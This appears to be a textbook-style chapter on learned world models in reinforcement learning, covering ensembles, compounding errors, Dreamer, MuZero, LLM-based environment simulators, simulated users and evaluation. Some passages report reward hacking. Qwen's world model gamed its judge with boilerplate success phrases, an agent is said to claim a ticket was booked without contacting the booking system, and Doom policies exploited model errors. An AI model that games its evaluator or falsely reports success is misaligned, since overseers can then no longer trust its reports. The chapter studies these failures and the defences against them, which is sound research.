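A world model can learn from a record of what followed each action, whereas a reward model needs people, or something that stands in for them, to judge its training examples. Each record lists a state, an action and the next state, which the world model learns to predict. For example, the maze robot's log might include one attempt to go east from cell 7 that reached cell 8, and a later attempt in which the robot slipped and stayed in cell 7.

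### Fitting the records

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which is the *maximum-likelihood* objective:

maximise Σ ln p_θ(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over all the records, and s′ is the state that followed action a in state s. Reversing the sign gives the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened, which is the same kind of loss that trains a reward model. Suppose the robot's attempts to go east succeeded nine times in ten. A model that predicts success with probability 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33. Predicting 0.8 gives 0.36 and predicting 0.99 gives 0.47, so the loss is lowest when the prediction matches the recorded frequency. For a continuous quantity, such as how far a cup slides, the network usually predicts a mean and a variance.

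The objective constrains the model's predictions only where the log has data. If the robot never entered one corner of the maze, any prediction about that corner fits the log equally well. More data from the same policy helps little, because that policy keeps visiting the same cells.

Engineers train an ensemble of world models, as they do with reward models, to find where the data are sparse. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) separates two sources of uncertainty in such an ensemble. The variance that each model predicts reflects randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove. Disagreement between the models reflects epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as engineers collect more data.

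Suppose three copies predict that a push will move a cup 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 cm, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The predictions nearly match, and all three allow for a little variation in the result. On a surface that the records barely cover, the copies might predict 4, 10 and 17 cm with the same standard deviation. These predictions are too far apart, given their small standard deviation, for all of them to be right. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes measuring this disagreement by the KL divergence between the predictions of pairs of copies. For the two copies furthest apart, it is 0.08 nats in the first case and 338 nats in the second.

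The same idea works for whole rollouts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) simulates many runs from one state and, in one version, keeps each run on the same copy of the model throughout. The spread among runs from the same copy then reflects randomness, and the gap between the copies' averages reflects missing data. In tests on simulated robots, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) found that a fixed threshold on ensemble uncertainty roughly marked the edge of the training data.

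### How errors build up

A world model can be used to look many steps ahead by making each predicted state the starting point for the next prediction. If each prediction is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, every step of a 50-step rollout is correct only about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). With 99% accuracy per step, the figure rises to 61%, and reaching 90% requires about 99.8% accuracy per step.

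Real errors are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few difficult situations, such as collisions, more rollouts are error-free than this calculation suggests, and the others contain many errors. The damage from a first error also varies. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on controlling quadrotor drones, points out that after an error the model predicts from a state that differs from the true one. That state may be unlike anything in the records.

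The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how fast such errors can grow. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and each step multiplies an existing error by at most L. After H steps the error is at most

ε × (1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

With an error of 1 mm per step and 50 steps, the total error is at most about 10 mm if L is 0.9, 50 mm if L is 1, and 1.2 metres if L is 1.1. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is an example of the first case because it ends up in the same place from slightly different starts, and a pencil balanced on its tip is an example of the last.

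Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data collection and the model, and found that the system's dynamics had the strongest effect on how errors grow. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark of simple simulated environments, one model had fairly low error over short horizons but exponentially growing error over longer ones, so short tests can mislead. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell with time, probably because the object came to rest.

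The networks themselves cause part of the problem. On the simulated robots, errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without layer normalisation, a standard technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Adding it removed the explosions. Another approach is to avoid feeding predictions back into the model. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) planted a false fact in the predicted state of a text world model. The falsehood persisted in step-by-step rollouts, but its effect faded in a model that reasoned to a distant state without taking its own predicted states as new inputs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews a wider range of remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

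### Choosing what to predict

A model that predicts everything about the next state uses capacity on details that don't affect the task, including most of the details in a camera image. The main designs differ in how much of the next state they predict.

| Design | What it predicts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state model | The full state, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds | Needs sensors that measure the state |
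| Latent model (Dreamer) | A compact internal state, with outputs for the observation and the reward | Can lose small details that matter |
| Value-focused model (MuZero) | Reward, value and policy | Depends on one reward function |
| Video model | Future frames | Heavy computation, and realistic frames can be physically wrong |
| Language model | The next observation as text | The text may not show the whole state |

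*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version of Dreamer. An encoder compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Separate outputs reconstruct the observation and predict the reward. Training also brings the predicted latent state closer to the one the encoder computes from the real next observation. Rollouts need only the latent states and the reward output, so the system does not have to reconstruct images during them.

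The Dreamer team tested which signals mattered by preventing either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction, which needs no reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which uses a 400-million-parameter network to compress video frames and a 1.6-billion-parameter network to predict the dynamics. For Minecraft, each frame becomes 256 tokens and the model has a context of 192 frames. The model learned only from recorded play, and an agent trained inside it was the first to obtain diamonds without practicing in the game.

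MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, leaves out the reconstruction. It also turns the observation into a latent state and updates that state after each action, but it predicts only the reward, the value (the return expected from there on) and the policy (the moves that a search is likely to favour). Training compares these predictions with the rewards received, the later results and the moves the search chose, so the latent state doesn't have to resemble the board. MuZero mastered Go, chess, shogi and a range of Atari games without a built-in simulator of their rules.

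A value-focused model learns only what helps it predict value, so it depends on the reward it was trained with. If a maze robot earns reward only for speed, its model isn't trained to represent scratched paint. If the owner starts to care about the paint, the engineers probably have to retrain the model, while a model that reconstructs camera images may already represent the scratches. This difference matters with human feedback because the reward model often changes during training. However, reconstruction tends to favour whatever fills the image, so a tiny ball can affect the loss less than the wallpaper does, even if the ball matters more to the task.

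Video world models predict the frames that follow an action. Simple training objectives handle uncertain outcomes badly. If a cup is equally likely to fall left or right, the image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of both outcomes, which shows two faint cups. Generators that sample one possible future avoid this blur but can fail in other ways. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that often repeated frames and trained it further with reinforcement learning on robot videos, rewarding predictions that resembled the real frames. After a few hundred steps, a measure of visual error had improved by 9.2% and the model repeated frames less.

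### A language model as the environment

In software, observations are usually text or easy to turn into text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven kinds of environment: terminals, software engineering tools, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop operating systems, and tools called through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model predicts a text description of the screen instead of an image.

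One of the team's examples is the terminal command `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. It requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes the reply to a Python tool that formats JSON data. The model's input is a description of the machine, the earlier commands and their output, and this command. The machine lacks Node.js, the program that would have run the server.

The model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the output. Without Node.js, the server never started, so nothing answers on port 3000. The first program fails, and its `-s` option suppresses the error message. The Python tool therefore receives empty input, which isn't valid JSON. The model predicts the resulting error, normally "Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)". A model that only imitated typical output might have predicted neatly formatted data, because the command prints that when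 it succeeds.

The Qwen team collected more than 10 million trajectories. Some came from agents working on automatically generated tasks, some from public records such as terminal sessions, and some from the team's earlier work on training agents. Training had three stages.

In the first stage, the team continued pretraining an existing language model. The model learned to predict the text of each observation. It was also trained on text about subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control, because simulating a hospital's software, for example, requires some medical knowledge. Many turns contain little to learn from, such as when a tool only repeats its input, so the team measured how many of the words in each observation were new. Turns that returned new information counted fully towards the loss, while only 5% of the tokens in a plain echo did.

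The second stage taught the model to reason before predicting. For each of 10,250 examples, a general-purpose reasoning model wrote three attempts, and a judge model picked the best. The team kept the 7,094 examples whose best attempt was good enough.

The third stage used reinforcement learning to train the model to predict one turn from each of 92,308 trajectories. A judge model scored every prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and the team scaled the average to a maximum of 25. The team instructed the judge to require an exact match where the command determined the output, but only a plausible value for details such as process numbers. Some examples also had a program that awarded 25 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The team combined the two rewards in a nine-to-one ratio of judge to program.

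Here the world model is itself a policy trained against a learned judge, and it learned to exploit that judge. It began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. The team responded with the rule-based reward, exact matching for predictable content, and a strict separation between the model's reasoning and its prediction. These measures made exploitation harder, but nine-tenths of the reward still came from a judge.

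Training improved some qualities more than others. The smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, made 90% of its gains in format within about 90 steps, but took about 250 to do the same in consistency. Its factual accuracy rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 and stayed its lowest score. When the team ran the third stage on terminal data alone, scores on search, software engineering and tool calls also rose, by 5 to 12 points out of 100. The team attributes this to general knowledge of how environments respond. But the gains appeared within the first ten steps, so part of them may come from the model learning what the judge rewards.

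### Exact words or the same meaning

The maximum-likelihood objective has a weakness with text because it treats every token as worth predicting. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train one model both to act and to predict the results of its actions. They found that random identifiers and product names took a disproportionate share of the training signal. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.99 for a random digit with a probability of 0.01 and 0.5 for a meaningful word with a probability of 0.5. Lu and colleagues use a loss with a strength of p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for the digit and 0.25 for the word.

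*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards predictions for matching the meaning of the real observation, not its exact wording. A separate model compares the meaning of the two texts, and the prediction gets a reward of 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the original seven-billion-parameter model completed 13.0% of tasks. After training to reproduce the observations word for word, it completed 2.8%, and after training on meaning, 32.6%. The word-for-word version was also trained without writing any reasoning, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

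Rewarding a world model directly for accurate predictions can also help, but average accuracy doesn't show which predictions improved. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the next state in text games, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 33% to 63%. Most of the gain came from actions that don't change the state, where accuracy rose from 39% to 84%. For actions that do change the state, where a policy most needs a world model, accuracy rose only from 24% to 34%.

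### Simulators that look things up

A language world model whose only input is a text history has trouble with changes that the text doesn't show. Deleting a file usually prints nothing, but trying to read it twenty commands later should fail. The state, such as a company's database, can also be far too large for a prompt. Two designs from October 2026 address these problems by making the simulator an agent with its own tools.

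*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system that simulates an environment using only old records of it. Trace2Env condenses the records into a "worldbook" of available actions, recurring rules and examples of real responses. During a simulation, a language model uses the worldbook, a list of what is currently true, and a log of the episode so far to propose an observation and a change to the list. A separate program checks the change before saving it. For example, if the agent deletes a file, the list keeps a record of the deletion.

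Long and colleagues had an agent solve tasks inside each simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real game. The comparison simulator was a prompted language model without a worldbook.

| Game and simulator | Success when the agent plays the real game | Success inside the simulator | Success of the simulated actions in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompt only | 93% | 97% | 3% |
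| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompt only | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

In one case, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with a command that ALFWorld doesn't support. The prompted simulator reported success and kept its later responses consistent with that mistake, so the agent finished a task it would have failed in the real game. Trace2Env correctly left the box in the agent's hands, and the agent then found the right command. The ALFWorld difference is large, while the SciWorld difference is six tasks out of 40. The comparison also leaves out a simulator trained the way Qwen's was. On single predictions in a terminal, recorded examples helped more than the rules the system derived from them.

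In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) let the simulator query the live system through read-only tools. To predict the result of a refund request, it might read the customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy, and the policy to find an exception. If each of three lookups has ten possible targets, a simulator that reads one item at a time needs at most four reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance can need hundreds.

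The simulator was used to choose among an agent's candidate plans without carrying any of them out. Success rates were on average 40 percentage points higher than with a prompted simulator, and 12 points higher than with a trained one where that comparison was available. However, the method needs a live system to query, and that system doesn't contain the effects of earlier simulated steps, so the simulator has to infer them from the history, as a prompted one does.

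### Simulated users

In a conversation, the environment is a person, so a *simulated user* replaces the simulated terminal. The training objective is the same, with the user's next message as the outcome to predict. Much of the relevant state is hidden, including what the person wants, already knows and will tolerate.

Many developers skip this training and instruct a general-purpose language model to play the user, as in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A world model trained on the benchmark's conversations learns to predict another language model's messages, which may differ from those of real customers. In its main experiments, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* replaced the benchmark's official simulated customer, GPT-4.1, with a Qwen model to save money, so its scores may not be comparable with those of other papers.

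There is little evidence on how simulated users differ from real people. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues described earlier, only the simulator fitted to real users' messages produced a clearly better assistant, but the experiment doesn't show which traits made the difference. One plausible explanation is that chatbots learn to be clearer, more patient and more cooperative than many people who ask for help.

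Checking a simulated user is harder than checking a simulated terminal. Engineers can rerun a command on a fresh copy of the machine, but they can't return a person to the same moment and try a different reply. They can only compare groups of conversations, for example by how often users give up, change their minds or leave out something important. Too much cooperation would be a serious fault in a simulated user because, as Wolfe notes in *Agentic World Models*, an agent can announce that a plane ticket is booked without ever contacting the booking system. A simulated customer who thanks the agent and leaves would make that failure look like a success, much as the prompted simulator did with the tissue box.

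## Optimising a policy inside a world model

A world model lets a policy try actions without taking them in the real environment. Developers use it to plan a few steps ahead, to train a policy entirely on predictions, or to add short predictions to real data. These uses differ in how long the policy relies on predictions before a real observation corrects them.

### Planning, imagination and mixed data

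In planning, the system consults the world model every time it has to act. It predicts the results of several sequences of actions, picks the best sequence, carries out only the first action, observes what really happened, and plans again. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. A common score for a sequence of H actions is

score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂(H−1) + γᴴ × V̂(s_H)

Here the r̂ terms are the predicted rewards, and V̂ is a learned estimate of the return from the last predicted state onwards.

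Suppose the maze robot plans three moves ahead with γ = 0.9. If it doesn't slip, a plan that leaves it five moves from the exit scores 0.9³ × 0.9⁴, or about 0.48, and a plan that leaves it seven moves away scores about 0.39. The robot makes the first move of the better plan, then plans again from the cell it actually occupies, so prediction errors build up over at most three moves.

Planning requires computation at every step. TD-MPC2, a widely used method, tests 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds, making 9,216 predictions per action. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) starts from five sequences proposed by a learned policy and adjusts each one in the direction that raises its predicted score. This needs only 15 predictions per action, although each also requires a gradient calculation. On 24 simulated control tasks, it improved on the underlying policy and could beat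 TD-MPC2's planner.

Developers can also train a policy entirely on *imagined trajectories*. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next state, a reward predictor scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy. The Dreamer systems work this way. The trained policy acts quickly because it does no planning, and training in imagination avoids damage to hardware. However, the policy is not corrected by real observations during this training.

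A middle option is to train the policy on a mix of real data and short imagined rollouts. This approach goes back to Dyna, a method Richard Sutton published in 1991. One five-step rollout from each of 10,000 recorded states gives 50,000 predicted transitions. At the 98% per-step accuracy assumed earlier, 90% of five-step rollouts contain no error, compared with 36% of 50-step rollouts.

### Monsters that never fire

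*Model exploitation* is behaviour that looks good inside a world model only because the model is wrong there. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* gives a well-known example from a level of the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the game. The world model learned from random play, as in the paper's car-racing experiment, but it also predicted whether the player would die.

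In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy received the world model's internal memory as an input, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made exploitation harder by adding randomness. At each step, the model predicts a mixture of possible outcomes, such as a monster firing or waiting, and the temperature, τ, controls how randomly the system samples from that mixture.

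| Temperature (τ) | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At τ = 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Policies trained at this setting got almost perfect scores in the model but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. The best real score came at τ = 1.15, where fireballs in the model moved more erratically than real ones, which made the simulated game harder.

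The imagined and real scores were closest at a temperature of τ = 1.30, where they differed by only 21 steps. A policy can't depend on a false regularity if random variation keeps breaking it, so most of the benefit of exploiting the model had disappeared. The model still could not keep track of the number of monsters, but the extra randomness lowered the imagined scores, which offset errors in the policy's favour. The imagined score was 277 steps too high at τ = 1.00 and 174 too low at τ = 1.15, so the close match may be partly luck. Finding a good temperature required testing policies in the real game.

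### Limiting trust in the model

The simplest defence is to keep rollouts short, so that the policy has few steps in which to reach a state that the model gets wrong. But a five-step rollout ends before the robot can reach an exit eight moves away, so the policy has to rely on the value estimate V̂, which can also be too high. Spieler and Behnke point to evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates values.

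Other defences use an ensemble to estimate where the world model is unreliable. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the standard deviation of the copies' predictions for each number in the predicted state, then averages these standard deviations. In the earlier example, where three copies predicted the cup's slide, the standard deviation is 0.1 cm on the familiar surface and 6.5 cm on the unfamiliar one.

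MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed dataset, subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty u from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

If each push has a predicted reward of 1 and λ is 0.1, the penalty reduces the reward to 0.99 for the familiar push and 0.35 for the unfamiliar one. The penalty fails if the false reward is large enough. If the world model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 for the unfamiliar push, the penalty reduces it only to 9.35, so optimisation still favours that push.

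MOReL, also from 2020, sets a threshold on the disagreement between the copies instead. When a rollout crosses it, the rollout ends with a low reward, so the policy gains nothing from rewards predicted beyond that point. With a threshold of 1 cm, the unfamiliar push would end the rollout. Both methods need a setting that developers can't easily choose without real tests. Both also miss errors that all the copies share, as ensembles of reward models do.

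Training several large world models can take a lot of compute. Spieler and Behnke instead use an ensemble of value estimates, and define the uncertainty as the average of the estimates multiplied by their standard deviation. If the estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty is 10, and multiplying it by the penalty coefficient λ = 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.1. Including the average lets them use the same λ on tasks with very different rewards.

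Developers can also restrict the policy's actions directly. In *World4RL*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a robot policy inside a frozen video world model. The policy draws each action from a normal distribution, and they cap its standard deviation at 1, where a common setting allows about 7.4. The cap keeps most actions close to those in the world model's training data, but it doesn't stop the average action from drifting. They report success rates 16 percentage points higher in simulation and 25 points higher on real robots.

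### Training the simulator against its users

All these defences leave the world model's errors in place. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, try to remove the errors that a policy could exploit. The usual training objective rewards average accuracy on the recorded data, but a policy needs only one favourable error that it can reach repeatedly. They therefore choose the model M̂ that minimises the worst gap between a policy's value in the real environment M and in the model:

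min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Checking every policy to find the one whose value in the world model differs most from its value in the real environment would take too much computation. If similar states have similar values, this largest gap is provably at most a constant times the largest total one-step error that any policy can accumulate. Finding the worst policy then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the model's error. The policy trained on this reward acts in the real environment, and the model is trained to predict the resulting records, which are added to its training data. Policy training and model training then alternate.

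In the simplest test, an agent has to pass through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind blows downward. Random play seldom produced data from the gap, so the first model got the wind wrong. The method detected the error and collected more data there, and the new model predicted the wind correctly.

On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the hard regions, such as where a foot hits the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. This can reduce accuracy elsewhere. On a pendulum task, error in the hard regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

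Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the simulators and tested them in the real environment, here a standard physics program. These policies came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while policies trained in a simulator built with reward-seeking data and a standard training objective failed on three. Because the simulators differed in both data and training objective, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of seeking errors.

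Both simulators used a million steps in the real environment, which is probably enough to learn these simple tasks directly. The method therefore makes most sense when developers will reuse the simulator for many policies. Seeking out errors could be dangerous on a physical robot, since the model may be least accurate about crashes.

The guarantee weakens when the data don't match the policies. If a policy visits some region 20 times as often as it appears in the training data, the bound on the gap is at least 20 times looser. If the data never include that region, there is no guarantee.

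### The objection to caution

An uncertainty penalty doesn't distinguish a useful discovery from an error in the world model. Suppose a familiar route has a predicted return of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.1, while an untried shortcut has a predicted return of 8 and an uncertainty of 2. With λ = 1, the policy takes the shortcut, which scores 6 against 4.9. With λ = 2, it takes the familiar route, which scores 4.8 against 4. These scores are the same whether the shortcut exists or passes through a wall missing from the world model.

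Chen and colleagues add that caution can prevent the model from improving. If the cautious policy also gathers the new data, it collects more examples of what the model already predicts well. The policy may then learn nothing about how to recover when a disturbance pushes it into an unfamiliar state.

Their answer is to train two policies that share one world model. The main policy imitates an expert's demonstrations and avoids uncertainty, while an explorer seeks it out:

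main reward = D − 10 × U

explorer reward = D + 10 × U × G

D measures how closely the behaviour resembles the expert's, and U is the ensemble's disagreement. G ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the main policy seems able to return to good behaviour within five predicted steps. The explorer therefore looks for states that are unfamiliar but recoverable. It controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode, in 15 short bursts. Developers deploy only the main policy.

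Chen and colleagues report consistent gains in imitation and robustness across locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks. But G comes from the same world model whose errors the explorer is meant to find, so the model could wrongly predict that a fall is recoverable.

This reply works only if developers can collect new data. With a fixed dataset, no calculation can show whether the shortcut exists, and a cautious policy gives up some real opportunities to avoid false ones. Several recent robotics projects collect more data. They drop the KL penalty so that the policy can try new behaviour, and update the world model with records of what the policy did.

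### Robots trained on predicted video

World models for robots tend to overestimate how well a policy performs. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them learns little about how attempts fail. *VLAW* (2026) calls this over-optimism and corrects it with real rollouts that include failures. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) feeds rollouts from each updated policy back into the world model's training.

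Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, tested this approach on a policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements. They first trained a video world model on a large public collection of robot recordings, then on the policy's own attempts, including failures. They then trained the policy only on video predicted by the world model, using a separate reward model to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

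The evaluation used four manipulation tasks in a conventional simulator in place of the real world. Every method had the same number of recorded attempts. With 128 attempts, the average success rate rose from 33.6% to 47.1%, compared with 37.3% for DPO on pairs of successful and failed attempts. With 1,280 attempts, it reached 57.6%, compared with 42.4% for DPO, widening the margin from 9.8 to 15.2 points.

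The policy also learned to recover from mistakes. When a square block hit the stick it was supposed to fit over, the original policy kept pushing. The new policy lifted the block, realigned it and tried again, although no demonstration had shown this.

On a real robot, the original policy succeeded in 16 of 30 trials (53%), the DPO policy in 18 (60%) and the policy trained in the world model in 21 (70%). With so few trials, this result alone is weak evidence.

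*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a video world model with a hand-built simulator on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per task. GPT-4o judged from the predicted video whether the robot had completed each task.

| Task | Original policy | Trained in the hand-built simulator | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
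| Put an eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The hand-built simulator contained copies of these tasks, while the world model's training didn't include them, so the results probably understate the world model's advantage. The world model may have done better partly because training on real video made its images closer to what the robot's camera sees. However, there were only a few tasks, and performance on closing a drawer did not improve.

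Sharma and colleagues also tried imitation, training the original policy to copy the imagined attempts that GPT-4o had judged successful. The resulting policy averaged 29% over the four tasks, about the same as before, compared with 68% for reinforcement learning. They suggest that copying made the policy more vulnerable to unrealistic physics in the imagined videos and to wrong verdicts from GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning is still exposed to these errors, because a policy can earn reward from a video in which the eggplant ends up in the sink by an impossible route. They recommend safety checks before anyone uses such policies where failures matter.

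Training the policy in the world model from one real image of the drawer raised its success at closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but its performance on other tasks generally fell. Updating the world model with about 100 real attempts per task, then training the policy in it again, raised success at closing the drawer to 95%.

*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) later found a similar benefit. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, while the best competing policy reached 61.4%.

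### Agents trained in Qwen-AgentWorld

World models for software agents predict text instead of video. *Qwen-AgentWorld* trained a 35-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning in its larger simulator, which has 397 billion parameters, and then tested the agent on real tools.

One experiment used 4,000 simulated environments built from a small number of real records of OpenClaw, an agent platform that handles tasks such as scheduling and email. None of the world model's training data came from OpenClaw. Training in these environments raised the agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on Claw-Eval and from 47.9 to 55.0 on QwenClawBench. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the same environments, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, which suggests that the world model's specialised training mattered.

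On tasks that require many tool calls, simulation alone hardly helped. Performance improved when the team gave the simulator instructions for each task, for example to return an error, withhold part of a result or let half of a batch operation fail.

| Agent's training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated practice | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
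| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The team sees controlled difficulty as a way to expose weaknesses that seldom show up with real tools. But the simulator's instructions also specified what state the tools should be in after a successful attempt. The team attributes the plain version's failure to too little information about the environment, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the added information from the benefit of harder practice. Simulated training also needs a detailed description of the starting state.

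One web search experiment compared simulated practice with practice on a live search engine. The simulator generated 1,000 fictional worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market with products that don't exist, so the agent couldn't answer questions about them from memory or later mistake an invented fact for a real one. The simulator also kept complete answers out of the search summaries, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found.

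The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 real tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the web. Its item score combines the share of the agent's entries that are right with the share of the required entries it finds. Simulated practice raised the agent's score from 34.0% to 50.3%, while an agent trained on the live search engine reached 45.6%. A much larger agent, which started at 70.1%, gained 3.9 points from simulated practice.

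Agents trained in the simulator went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while those trained on the live search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5, because real search summaries often contained enough to answer. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, and only the simulator's summaries were designed to leave out answers. A live search engine with shortened summaries might have the same effect, so the result is stronger evidence for making training harder than for using a simulator.

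The Qwen team also trained an agent only to predict how environments respond, with no practice at completing tasks. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a terminal, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and it improved on six other benchmarks. When its written reasoning on the terminal tasks predicted the next response, the prediction was correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9% before the training. In one task, it correctly predicted that a mail server would reject a message before reaching the setting it had planned to change, so it changed a different setting and succeeded. The version without this training predicted wrongly and ran out of time.

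## Evaluating world models

Researchers usually need human judgments to tell whether a reward model is right, but they can check a world model's predictions against what actually happened. They can do this in several ways, and a world model can do well on one test and badly on another.

| Test | What testers compare | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction | The predicted next state with the recorded one | Small errors at decisive moments, and errors that build up |
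| Long rollout | Many predicted steps with a real run of the same actions | Errors on actions that the real run didn't include |
| Visual and physical plausibility | Predicted video with real footage, or with a judge's idea of physics | Whether the video follows the robot's actions |
| Agreement on returns | A policy's success in the model with its real success | False successes and false failures that cancel out |
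| Policy ranking | The order of several policies in the model with their real order | How well any policy performs, and policies unlike those tested |
| Performance after training | Real results with and without the world model | Which part of the training caused the result |

### Accuracy where decisions turn

Suppose engineers have two world models of the 25-cell maze. The first is right about 80% of the cells, and the robot never needs to enter the five it gets wrong. The second is right about 96%, but it predicts that the robot can drive through a wall beside the exit, so a robot that relies on it gets stuck.

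World models are trained to predict accurately across all the recorded data, but control needs accuracy in the states where a small difference changes the best action. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's likelihood (the probability it gave to recorded outcomes) with the reward it earned when used for planning. On data from expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole range of states.

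In a more direct test, they took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, so the worse model would have scored better on a test of one-step accuracy. In the example they plotted, the two models led to similar plans except at one moment.

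Lambert and colleagues also tried weighting training data near an expert's run more heavily. This helped when data were scarce but made results more variable with larger datasets, and it requires knowing a good run in advance. Value-focused models such as MuZero avoid much of the mismatch.

### Convincing video

Realistic footage is a poor guide to whether a video world model is useful for control. In the benchmark *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial video generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 got the highest visual scores but showed limited gains on measures specific to robots. *World-in-World* (2025) tested world models by letting agents use them to choose actions in four environments. Task success depended more on how well the video followed the actions than on how good it looked.

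Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, checked which automatic measures are worth using. People rated robot episodes generated by video world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a competition, scoring each episode from 0 to 3 by comparing it with a real run. Episodes with the right outcome got a 2 or 3 and those with the wrong outcome got a 0 or 1, with the higher score in each pair going to episodes with better visual quality.

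The stability of the main objects' appearance from frame to frame correlated with these ratings at 0.88. The stability of the background and of fine texture correlated negatively (−0.45 and −0.42), because a model that ignores the robot's actions and produces a still picture scores well on both. A language model's judgments of contact, friction and force also had a slightly negative correlation (−0.11), which Ma and colleagues attribute to such judges' weak understanding of physics. Visual quality counted toward the ratings, which accounts for some of their agreement with visual measures.

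Test length also mattered because errors compound over a rollout. Over 40 seconds, several general-purpose video models began plausibly, then lost the camera's viewpoint or changed an object into something else.

### AgentWorldBench

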